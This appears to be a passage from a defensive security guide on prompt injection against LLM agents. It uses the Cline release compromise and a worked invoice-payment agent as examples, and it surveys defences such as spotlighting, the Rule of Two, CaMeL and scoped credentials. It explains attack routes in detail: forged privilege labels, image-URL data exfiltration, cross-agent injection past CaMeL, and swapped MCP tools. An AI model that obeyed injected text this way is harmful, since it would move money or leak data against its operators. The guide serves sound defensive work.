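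The link between the January issue and the stolen token is an inference, although a strong one. Bargury attributes the whole attack to the issue's author with high confidence. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February, but could not be sure how the attacker got in.

Cline describes the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. This fairly describes the harm that occurred, but the attacker had installed a powerful agent on people's computers without their consent and could have installed something worse.

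Cline's restrictions on the agent's permissions worked, since nobody altered the source code. A team that looked only at the permissions might reasonably have judged the agent harmless. Step 3 of the session would have been more likely to reveal the attack, because it includes anything the agent can save where another program will read it. The path from the issue title to the cache to the release job had no independent control. Khan recommended removing the agent's shell access, keeping the cache out of release jobs and using separate publishing identities for nightly versions. Cline removed the agent, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived tokens for the command-line tool.

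In *GitLost*, Levi (2026) used an issue in a public GitHub project to make an agent disclose data from the same organisation's private projects. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Microsoft's Azure DevOps service could steer coding agents that act with a developer's permissions.

### An invoice with a new bank account

Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and sends the invoice company a PDF invoice for £4,200. The supplier number, purchase order and amount are correct, but the invoice lists a new bank account for payment.

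The thief controls the subject line, message, file name and attachment, including any text too pale for a person to notice. The attack doesn't need hidden text, because invoices normally include bank details and a supplier that had really changed banks would send much the same document. The account number is only data while the agent compares it with the supplier record, but it becomes an instruction if the agent sends money to that account.

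From there, the text can influence both of the agent's consequential actions. The agent might put the thief's account number in the payment request. It should notice that the number differs from the supplier record and refer the invoice to a clerk, but in step 3 we assume that it doesn't. The first independent control is then the £5,000 threshold. The £4,200 payment goes through because it is below the threshold and the payment service doesn't check who receives the money. If the same invoice contained hidden instructions, it could also lead the agent to request further payments until the account was empty.

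The attack can also succeed if the agent behaves correctly. The agent refers the mismatch to a clerk and explains that the supplier appears to have changed banks. The clerk finds the invoice convincing and updates the supplier record. From then on, the agent pays the supplier's genuine invoices into the thief's account, and every check passes. The company deliberately gave the agent no memory, but the altered supplier record has the same effect as poisoned memory.

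The clerk is the first independent control on this path if they verify the change using information the thief can't write. Replying to the email would reach the thief, but phoning a number on file before the invoice arrived would probably reach the supplier.

### False data without an instruction

An attacker can also profit without giving the agent any instruction. Suppose an electrician works six hours at £80 an hour but invoices for sixteen, so the bill is £1,280 instead of £480. The supplier is genuine, the bank account is correct and the bill is within the purchase order's £2,000 limit for repairs, so the agent pays £800 too much.

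Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the agent is supposed to use the amount on the invoice, and it did. OpenAI discusses a similar problem in customer service, where someone falsely claims that a refund never arrived. A person or an agent handling the claim may believe it, so ordinary software limits how much either can refund to one customer.

The £2,000 limit on the purchase order could serve the same purpose for the electrician's invoice. At present only the model compares the invoice with the order, so the limit is not an independent control. If the payment service enforced it, the electrician could overcharge by at most £1,520 on this job. To catch the £800, the company needs information that the electrician can't write, such as confirmation of the hours from the manager who ordered the work.

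The session produces these three entries.

| Field | Payment to a new account | Changed supplier record | Overstated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Anyone who can email the mailbox | Anyone who can email the mailbox, most convincingly from a real supplier's account | A genuine supplier |
| Path | Invoice, model's context, account number in the payment request, bank | Invoice, model's context, referral to a clerk, supplier record, later payments | Invoice, model's context, amount in the payment request, bank |
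| Effect | A thief receives up to £5,000 a payment without approval, and up to £400,000 in total | A thief receives all payments to that supplier until someone notices | The company overpays by £800, and by up to £1,520 if the purchase order's limit holds |
| Limiting control | Only the £5,000 threshold. The payment service should take the account number from the supplier record | A clerk's judgement. The clerk should phone a number already on file, and the payment service should require approval for the first payment to a changed account | Only the £5,000 threshold. The payment service should enforce the purchase order's limit and require the manager's confirmation of hours |
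| Owner | Developer, who will add the lookup | Finance director, who sets the rules for changing supplier records | Finance director, who decides which orders need confirmation |
| Trigger for review | A change to the payment service or its request format | A new way to edit supplier records, or a new tool for the agent | A new type of purchase order |

The architect should block the release until the payment service checks the account number. The overstated hours are less urgent. A busy clerk paying the invoice by hand might not have known how long the electrician worked either, so the finance director could reasonably accept that risk for small jobs.

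## Choosing a design that limits injected instructions

If the payment service took the account number from the supplier record, that would block one way to steal money, but the same model would still read strangers' email and request payments. The architect can try to make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions, or can change the design so that following them does little harm. The first approach takes little work and is worth doing, but the company can't rely on it to protect £400,000.

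### Making the model less likely to obey

One technique is to mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. Delimiting puts symbols around a document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a character such as "^", so that the mark runs through the whole text. Encoding converts the document into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read but looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

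Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting cut the attack success rate from about 60% to about 30%. In a summarising task, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. These are large effects, but the models are old and the attack was simple. The researchers don't recommend delimiting, because more effective methods are also easy to implement. They also warn that an attacker who learns the system prompt could defeat delimiting by inserting their own symbols.

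Google tried a form of spotlighting on Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. This suggests that marking disrupts particular wordings more than it helps the model recognize where the data begins.

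A second technique is to train the model to rank instructions by privilege. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares an ordinary language model to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges. It proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the original three privilege levels to five and treats a violation at the top level as more serious than one at the bottom.

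Ranking works only if the harness labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged label, and that researchers have exploited this by forging such labels inside tool output. If the invoice agent's harness mistakenly put an email in the user's role, the training would make the model more likely to follow instructions injected in that email.

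The third technique is to use a filter, a separate program (often another model) that screens text for injection attempts before the agent acts on it. A filter has to recognise the attack, and EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because it was worded like a request to an employee. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors advertise catching 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade". Filters do much worse against attackers who adapt, as Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers*.

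None of these techniques creates a boundary like that of a parameterised query, where the database never interprets the supplier's name as SQL. The model still processes the hostile text and may follow it. The company should still mark its emails and use a well-trained model, since both reduce how often an attack reaches the other controls.

### Which powers to keep apart

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for designs that can leak data. It checks whether an agent can read private data, whether it also takes in text from untrusted sources, and whether it has any channel through which stolen data could leave. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending private data out. Copilot had all three at the time of EchoLeak, because it read internal files and outside email, and an image's web address could be used to send data out.

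The trifecta covers only data theft, but a hijacked invoice agent could pay a thief without leaking any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers this case by adding changes of state, meaning changes to anything that lasts, such as a file or a bank balance.

| Property | Meta's wording | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" | Reads email from anyone |
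| B | "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | Reads supplier records and uses the payment service |
| C | "An agent can change state or communicate externally" | Sends payments |

Meta says that until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three without starting a fresh context should not operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The invoice agent has all three properties.

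Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant that manages a user's inbox. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only email from trusted senders, remove B by giving it no access to real data, or restrict C by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

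Willison likes the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent combining untrusted input with the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

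Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection in principle, but it requires the developer to know which systems are sensitive. Cline's issue-sorting agent couldn't change the source code, so a developer could easily have decided that it lacked B. The shared cache turned out to be a sensitive system, but only someone who had already traced the path to the release job would have classified it that way. The Rule of Two is a good first check on a design, but the team still has to trace what the agent can write and who or what reads it later.

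David C repeats a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule came from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger has no right to read the invoice company's supplier records or spend its money, so a model reading the stranger's email should be unable to do either.

The privilege-drop rule is stricter than Meta's Rule of Two in one respect. The Rule of Two allows an agent to read strangers' email and private records if it can't send anything, while the privilege-drop rule would also remove its access to the records. Few of the agents that companies want would meet the stricter rule. It is most useful for deciding where to divide a system, because each part can then have the privileges of the people whose text it reads.

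### Six patterns and their costs

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to make that division. They start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern makes the agent less general.

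| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the developer didn't foresee, and any response to the results | Trigger a listed action, if the attacker can write the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing the plan after finding something unexpected | Alter what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
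| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document | Get a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | The planner's ability to react to what the text says | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
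| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Steps that the model can't program before seeing the data | Alter the values the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query or action | Answers that depend on the user's exact words | Influence the query before the deletion |

How much a design pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the agent's job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect plan-then-execute to limit an email and calendar assistant only slightly, because strangers' text should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it can plan to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry could change the email's contents but not its recipient. A similar restriction limits an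 agent that answers questions from a database more, because the agent can no longer check whether its first query's results answer the question.

A fixed list of tools also doesn't stop an injected instruction from changing the arguments passed to them. The researchers describe an assistant whose plan for tidying a user's files contains only commands to find and move files. An injected instruction could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The plan therefore has to fix the important arguments as well as the tools.

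In one example of the map-reduce pattern, an agent searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it should be included. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into including it, but they could have done the same by sending a real invoice.

A restricted answer protects better when it can carry less information. For a coding agent that reads untrusted documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only a formal description of each function, with names of up to 30 characters. In his review *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) wonders whether even that is safe, since an attacker could invent a function name that reads like an order to delete files. A yes or no, a number or an entry from an existing list leaves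 much less room for an injected instruction.

### How CaMeL works

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a gap in the pattern and presented CaMeL, a system that closes it. Willison (2025) explains both the pattern and CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

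Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the task without reading the notes. The quarantined model then reads them to find the address. An attacker who has edited the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the plan the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

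CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan and tracks every value in it. CaMeL takes five steps to handle a simpler request, which is to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
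2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tool that fetches the email. It stores the email as a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return its answer in a set format, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's label as untrusted.
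5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call. In this case, the policy lets the assistant write only to trusted recipients, and the system can ask the user about any other address.

A hostile email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the email. If the email supplies a false address, the policy can catch the address by its label. The email can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

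Security researchers call this kind of tracking information-flow control. It is finer-grained than NVIDIA's taint tracing, which would mark every payment the invoice agent makes. CaMeL could track whether a payment's account number came from the supplier record or from an email.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals across a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel service. The attacks appear in tool results while the agent works on an ordinary task. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes (its utility).

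In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams in which one agent gives work to several specialist agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, first without CaMeL and then with CaMeL protecting each agent separately.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
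| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers left CaMeL's policies switched off, so these figures measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance. They also warn that GPT-5.5's undefended score does not show immunity, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested with them. AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak against the newest models to show much of CaMeL's benefit, which is that it blocks whole classes of attack regardless of wording.

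On the original single-agent benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted copy of CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, lets the model keep choosing tools as results arrive. It completed 59 tasks with a low attack success rate. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so CaMeL might do better in its own setup.

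Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a smaller loss with newer models. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, and models that are better at programming make fewer mistakes at this. The researchers also had to describe each tool's output format, which any company using CaMeL would need to do once for each tool.

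*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A company whose agent pays people should expect a result closer to this than to the one without policies, because it needs the checks. Without them, a hostile document could still supply the account number for a planned payment.

AgentDojo's tasks may also make defences in general look more effective than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on less predictable tasks. The best, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on the new ones.

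### CaMeL's limits and its successors

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users must write and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval requests may tire people into agreeing. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but says that asking ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous". A business can at least have its architect write the policies.

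In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all crossed from one agent to another. In their demonstration, a user asks a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent never shows the database text to its privileged model, but it pastes the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model reads the hostile instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

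Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into one part for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions. No attack succeeded against it, but it lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by an average of 3.2 points more than protecting each agent separately did.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a variable to "true" and changes it to "false" only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the variable unchanged, so CaMeL never labels it as secret, and anyone who sees its value knows the balance is high. A second gap is that CaMeL retries after a blocked attempt, so an attacker who can observe whether each attempt was blocked can learn a secret one bit at a time.

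Their alternative is a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that the language's interpreter follows these rules. An agent built in LLMbda resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and its utility was about the same as CaMeL's without policy checks. The proof doesn't cover whether a company has labelled its data correctly or written a sensible policy.

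CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so the agent may have done most of a task before CaMeL finds a forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It sometimes rejects a safe program because it simplifies loops, which adds paths the program could never take.

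One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted text. At the invoice company, this rule would block every payment, because the amount always comes from the invoice. The company would need an exception for amounts that ordinary software has checked against a purchase order, and it would have to think through each such exception as carefully as the original rule.

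In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) try to recover the flexibility that a fixed plan gives up. They also have the model write a program, but that program can call a model again, with the results so far, to write another. A type checker, which rejects rule-breaking programs before they run, holds the second program to the same or stricter rules. They report higher utility than CaMeL on AgentDojo. Hostile text may influence the second program, so much of the protection depends on how tightly the developer has written the rules.

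Fides, another system from 2025, labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such defences. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both CaMeL and Fides to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while the Fides version added 29.6 times because it sent the planner the full history at every step. An attack that altered the pixels on the screen still got past the strongest checks.

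### Redesigning the invoice agent

The invoice company's request never changes, so it doesn't need a model to write a new program each time. A developer can write the program once and the architect can review it. The design is then a form of map-reduce in which a model does the reading and ordinary software does everything else.

1. For each email, the harness starts a model with a fresh context containing only that email and its attachment. The model has no tools and no access to company records. It returns six fields: supplier number, purchase order number, invoice number, date, amount and bank account number.
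2. Ordinary code checks the format of each field. The amount must be a number, for example, and the supplier number must already exist.
3. The code finds the purchase order and checks that it belongs to the supplier and has enough money left on it. It also checks that the company hasn't already paid an invoice with that number from that supplier.
4. The code asks the payment service to pay the supplier, identified by number. The payment service looks up the bank account in the supplier record, which neither the model nor the matching code can edit. The code uses the account number on the invoice only for comparison, and refers the invoice to a clerk if the two differ.
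5. The payment service requires approval above £5,000, as before. When any check fails, the code tells the clerk which one.

The old agent had all three Rule of Two properties. The new model has only the first, since it reads strangers' email but can't reach anything sensitive or change anything. Code that doesn't follow written instructions now handles the records and the payment service. The design also comes close to satisfying the privilege-drop rule, because a hijacked model can only submit false invoice details, which the email's sender could have put in an invoice anyway.

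The £5,000 threshold resembles a Google proposal that Willison (2025) welcomes in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*. In that proposal, a policy engine outside the model might block purchases above $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500.

| Threat | Effect on the old agent | Effect on the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with a thief's bank account | The thief receives up to £5,000 a payment | The code refers it to a clerk. If a hijacked model hides the new account number, the money goes to the genuine supplier |
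| Hidden instruction to make more payments | The agent could empty the account | The model has no payment tool and returns one set of fields per email |
| Supplier's reminder with the original invoice | The company pays twice | The code refuses the second payment |
| Supplier details leaked in a payment reference | A few characters leak with each payment | The model never sees other suppliers' details |
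| Clerk persuaded to change a supplier's account | The thief receives later payments | No change. The clerk still has to phone a number already on file |
| Electrician who overstates hours | The company overpays by £800 | The company still overpays by £800, and the purchase order now limits the excess to £1,520 |

The last two threats remain because they rely on false information, and the design still has to accept information from someone. A dishonest supplier could also bill twice for the same work under a new invoice number, and the code would pay such invoices until the purchase order ran out. Changing a supplier record is now the easiest way for a thief to redirect money. The total paid over a period still needs its own limit in case someone changes a record or steals the payment credential.

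### What the company gives up

If a supplier left out the purchase order number, the old agent might have worked out the right order from the description of the goods. It might also have split one invoice across two orders. The new design refers all such invoices to a clerk, even when the answer is obvious.

The time saved depends on how many of the suppliers' invoices fail a check. If 5% fail, the clerk receives 1,200 a year, or about five each working day. At ten minutes each, these take 200 hours, so the company still saves about 1,000 of the 1,200 hours that reviewing every invoice would take. If 30% fail, the referrals take all 1,200 hours and the company saves no time. Before it builds anything, the company can run the checks on last year's invoices to estimate the failure rate.

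The company could recover some of the lost convenience by giving the referred invoices to a second agent that can read them and the company's records, but whose only output is a note to the clerk. In Meta's terms, this agent has A and B, with C limited to a message that a person reads before acting. The clerk would need to treat the note with caution, because whoever wrote the invoice may have influenced the note.

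The new design makes one model call per invoice, which puts it at level 0 on NVIDIA's scale, while the old agent was at level 3. Many people wouldn't call the new design an agent. A fixed workflow like this is the better choice when a developer can write down the steps in advance, the model's answer fits into a few restricted fields, and a wrong action would be hard to reverse. Some suppliers may be able to send invoices as structured data, which ordinary software can read without a model.

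An agent is easier to justify when each step depends on what the previous one revealed, as in debugging, where a fixed workflow would be useless. The architect can instead keep production systems and private data out of the agent's reach, or use a system like CaMeL if the user's request contains enough information to plan the task. If the task requires untrusted text, sensitive access and consequential actions in one session, and no software can validate the result, a person has to approve the actions.

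## Restricting identity, tools and the runtime

In the redesigned invoice system, text from strangers no longer reaches a model that can make payments. An attacker could still steal the payment credential and send requests directly, or change a supplier record and wait for the next payment. The possible loss depends on what the credential allows and what the payment service checks.

### An identity of its own

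The quickest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an employee's login. The *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this practice the most pressing threat to agent systems today. Members of the foundation's working group reported that private equity firms had AI assistants reading email and files under partners' logins during due diligence, and that insurers had agents deciding claims under human adjusters' logins.

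When an agent uses an employee's credentials, its actions appear in the logs as the employee's. In Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a web page tricks such an agent into exporting a customer list at 2 a.m., and the security records show an ordinary export by a legitimate employee. The company also can't switch off the agent's access without locking the employee out.

The OpenID Foundation's most important recommendation is to give agents their own identities. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise issuing each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't listed. Many organisations that answered NIST's request for information want similar measures, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), though some, such as Okta, sell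 identity systems.

The invoice system needs two identities, one for the reading program, which can open one email at a time, and one for the matching code, which can look up records and request payments. If they shared an identity, anyone who took over the reading program could also request payments, despite the separation in the new design.

An identity also has to be hard to steal. Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string sent with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future* points out that a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen companies store tokens for agents that last four months, which are in practice permanent keys. The foundation thinks most agent tokens should expire within minutes.

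### One payment from task to bank

OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task, which the agent exchanges for narrower credentials as needed. Suppose the reading program extracts the details of a £1,200 invoice from supplier 4471, and the matching code finds an open purchase order with enough funds to cover it. The payment then takes five steps.

1. The platform that runs the matching code gives it a short-lived certificate, which proves that this program is running on the company's own servers. The developer doesn't have to store a password anywhere.
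2. The company's authorisation server, which issues credentials, creates a task token. The token records the matching code as the actor, the finance department as the party it acts for, and payment of one invoice against that purchase order as the purpose.
3. The matching code asks to exchange the task token for a payment credential. The server checks that the code is still in the registry and that the request fits the task. It issues a credential that works only at the payment service, for one payment of up to £1,200 to supplier 4471, in the next five minutes.
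4. The payment service checks the credential and the request against each other. It looks up the supplier's bank account and applies its own limits, including the £5,000 threshold.
5. The service sends the payment and logs the task, the actor, the department, the decision and the result. The credential expires.

A stranger's email started this task, but the stranger has no authority to delegate. The authority comes from the scope that the finance director signed, so the token records the finance department as the source of that authority. Neither the email's sender nor the model that read the email should be able to set that field.

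Most of the necessary standards already exist. NIST points to SPIFFE for identifying programs, OAuth 2.0 for delegating access, and an OAuth extension for specifying detailed limits on that access. Darinor explains that OAuth's token exchange, a standard since January 2020, can record both the person who delegated a task and the program that carries it out. Another extension ties a token to a secret key that stays with the program, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

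The OpenID Foundation says that existing token formats don't cleanly record the whole chain of delegation when one agent hands work to another, which then calls a third. The invoice system has only one step of delegation, so it can use an existing format.

None of these measures detects a false invoice. If the electrician bills for ten extra hours, the matching code still gets a valid credential to pay the bill. The credential is useful because the code can't use it to pay anything else.

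### Why a check at start-up fails

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at startup. The system then saves that access decision and reuses it.

An attacker later compromises the scheduling component. The agent still relies on the saved "allow" decision, so the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account-management functions. Because the agent is poorly isolated from other agents, the attacker then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds, reads data and manipulates payments.

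The original decision to grant access may have been reasonable, since nobody had yet compromised the component, but no later event could change it. The system could instead have checked, for each request, whether the current ticket required a change to that customer's account. The attacker might still have misused whatever the ticket allowed, but would have lost the standing access to everything else.

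The same mistake could cost the invoice company money even without a break-in. At 9 a.m. the matching code confirms that it may pay supplier 4471. At 10 a.m. a clerk suspects fraud and freezes the supplier. If the code relies on the 9 a.m. confirmation at 11 a.m., the payment goes through. Having the payment service check permission just before the money moves would prevent this.

The Five Eyes agencies want a central service to verify identity and authorisation for every request, while OpenAI concentrates on consequential actions. The difference hardly matters for an agent that handles 100 invoices a day, but a coding agent might read hundreds of files in one task, and its owner could reasonably reserve the full check for actions that change something. Either way, the company has to decide what happens when the checking service is down, and payments should wait until it is back.

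### The £20,000 daily cap

A limit on total spending also needs a check on every call, because the amount left changes with each payment. The company now caps what the payment service can pay without a person's approval at £20,000 in any 24 hours. Payments of all sizes average £15,000 a working day, so the cap leaves some room for busy days. Any request that would take the total over £20,000 waits for a clerk to approve it.

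Four payments of £5,000 now reach the limit, and taking the whole £400,000 would require 20 days in which nobody noticed.

The company applies the cap to any 24-hour period because, if the total reset at midnight, a thief could take £20,000 just before and another £20,000 just after. The service also has to reserve the money as soon as it accepts a request. Otherwise, two £2,000 requests arriving together when the total was £18,000 could both pass, bringing the total to £22,000.

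Weekends are a bigger problem because a thief could take up to £60,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning before anyone looked. Limiting automatic payments to office hours would prevent this and cause little disruption, since few suppliers expect money on a Sunday.

Only the finance director can raise the cap, and neither of the system's identities has permission to change it. A stolen credential is also less useful now, because the service pays only accounts in the supplier records, so a thief would also have to change a record or be a supplier. Still, £20,000 is well above the few thousand pounds at which this risk would be easy to accept.

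### Tools as grants of capability

A company that approves a familiar service for its agent may grant more access than it realizes. One connection to a support ticket system may let the agent search tickets, edit them and administer the system, though these are very different powers. OpenAI advises treating each connection as a grant of capability and keeping an inventory of what each one should be able to do.

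| Capability | Who holds it | Expected effect | Owner | Change that needs review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one email and its attachment | Reading program | Returns six fields | Developer | A new file type or output field |
| Look up suppliers and purchase orders | Matching code | Reads company records | IT security lead | Any power to edit records |
| Request a payment | Matching code | Pays up to £5,000 without approval, within the daily cap | Finance director | A new kind of payment or a higher limit |
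| Refer an invoice | Matching code | Shows a message to a clerk | Developer | Links or images in messages |

The system refuses anything outside the inventory. Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk* similarly advises denying everything by default and giving every agent a responsible owner. The owner matters most when a tool changes. For example, if the vendor updates the payment service to let programs add new payees, the service can now do something that the scope excludes, even though the matching code hasn't changed. The new action should stay blocked until the finance director has reviewed it.

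Attackers, as well as vendors, can change tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which each tool supplies its own description. The OpenID Foundation describes demonstrations in which a tool offering a "random fact of the day" looked harmless, then changed its behaviour to steal data or interfere with trusted tools. The security firm Invariant Labs used attacks of this kind to extract SSH keys, which give access to servers, from the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor.

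A list of approved tool names wouldn't stop such an attack, because the name stays the same. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend approving specific versions and checking them regularly. The company can't fix the version of a tool that runs on someone else's server, but a gateway can compare the tool's current description and list of actions with the approved copy and block the tool if they differ. This check still misses a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, so the tool's credentials and network access also have to be narrow.

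Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. OpenAI gives two examples: an agent that can both access sensitive data and send data externally could leak it, and an agent with both a command shell and unrestricted network access can bypass controls elsewhere. Four capabilities form six pairs, but 40 form 780, so a large company should start with pairs in which one tool reads private data and the other connects to outside systems.

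The invoice company could easily create such a pair by accident. The optional second agent, which writes the clerk a note about each referred invoice, has no tool for sending anything outside the company. But if the clerk's screen displays images in notes, a hostile invoice could make the agent include an image whose web address contains another supplier's details. The clerk's browser would send those details out when it requested the image, much as in EchoLeak. The developer can test for this by adding a fake supplier with a distinctive name to the records and checking whether that name ever reaches an outside address. Showing notes as plain text prevents this leak.

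### Isolating the runtime

A credential limits what an agent can ask other systems to do, but not what happens on the machine where the agent runs. A malicious PDF, for example, could exploit a bug in the software that extracts its text and run the attacker's code on that machine without manipulating the model.

For each invoice, the company therefore starts the reading program in a fresh container, an isolated environment that it deletes afterwards. The only company files in the container are one email and its attachment. The container can't start programs beyond those it needs or access the matching code's memory or credentials. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends such single-use infrastructure where possible, mainly for organisations training or evaluating highly capable agents.

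It also recommends a strict allow list for network access and a monitored gateway for the traffic that list permits. The reading program needs only one outside destination, the language model's provider. An attacker with an account at the same provider could still steal data if the container could send it to that account. EchoLeak's data left through an approved service in a similar way. The gateway should add the company's own model credential to each request and remove any other, so that the data can go only to the company's account.

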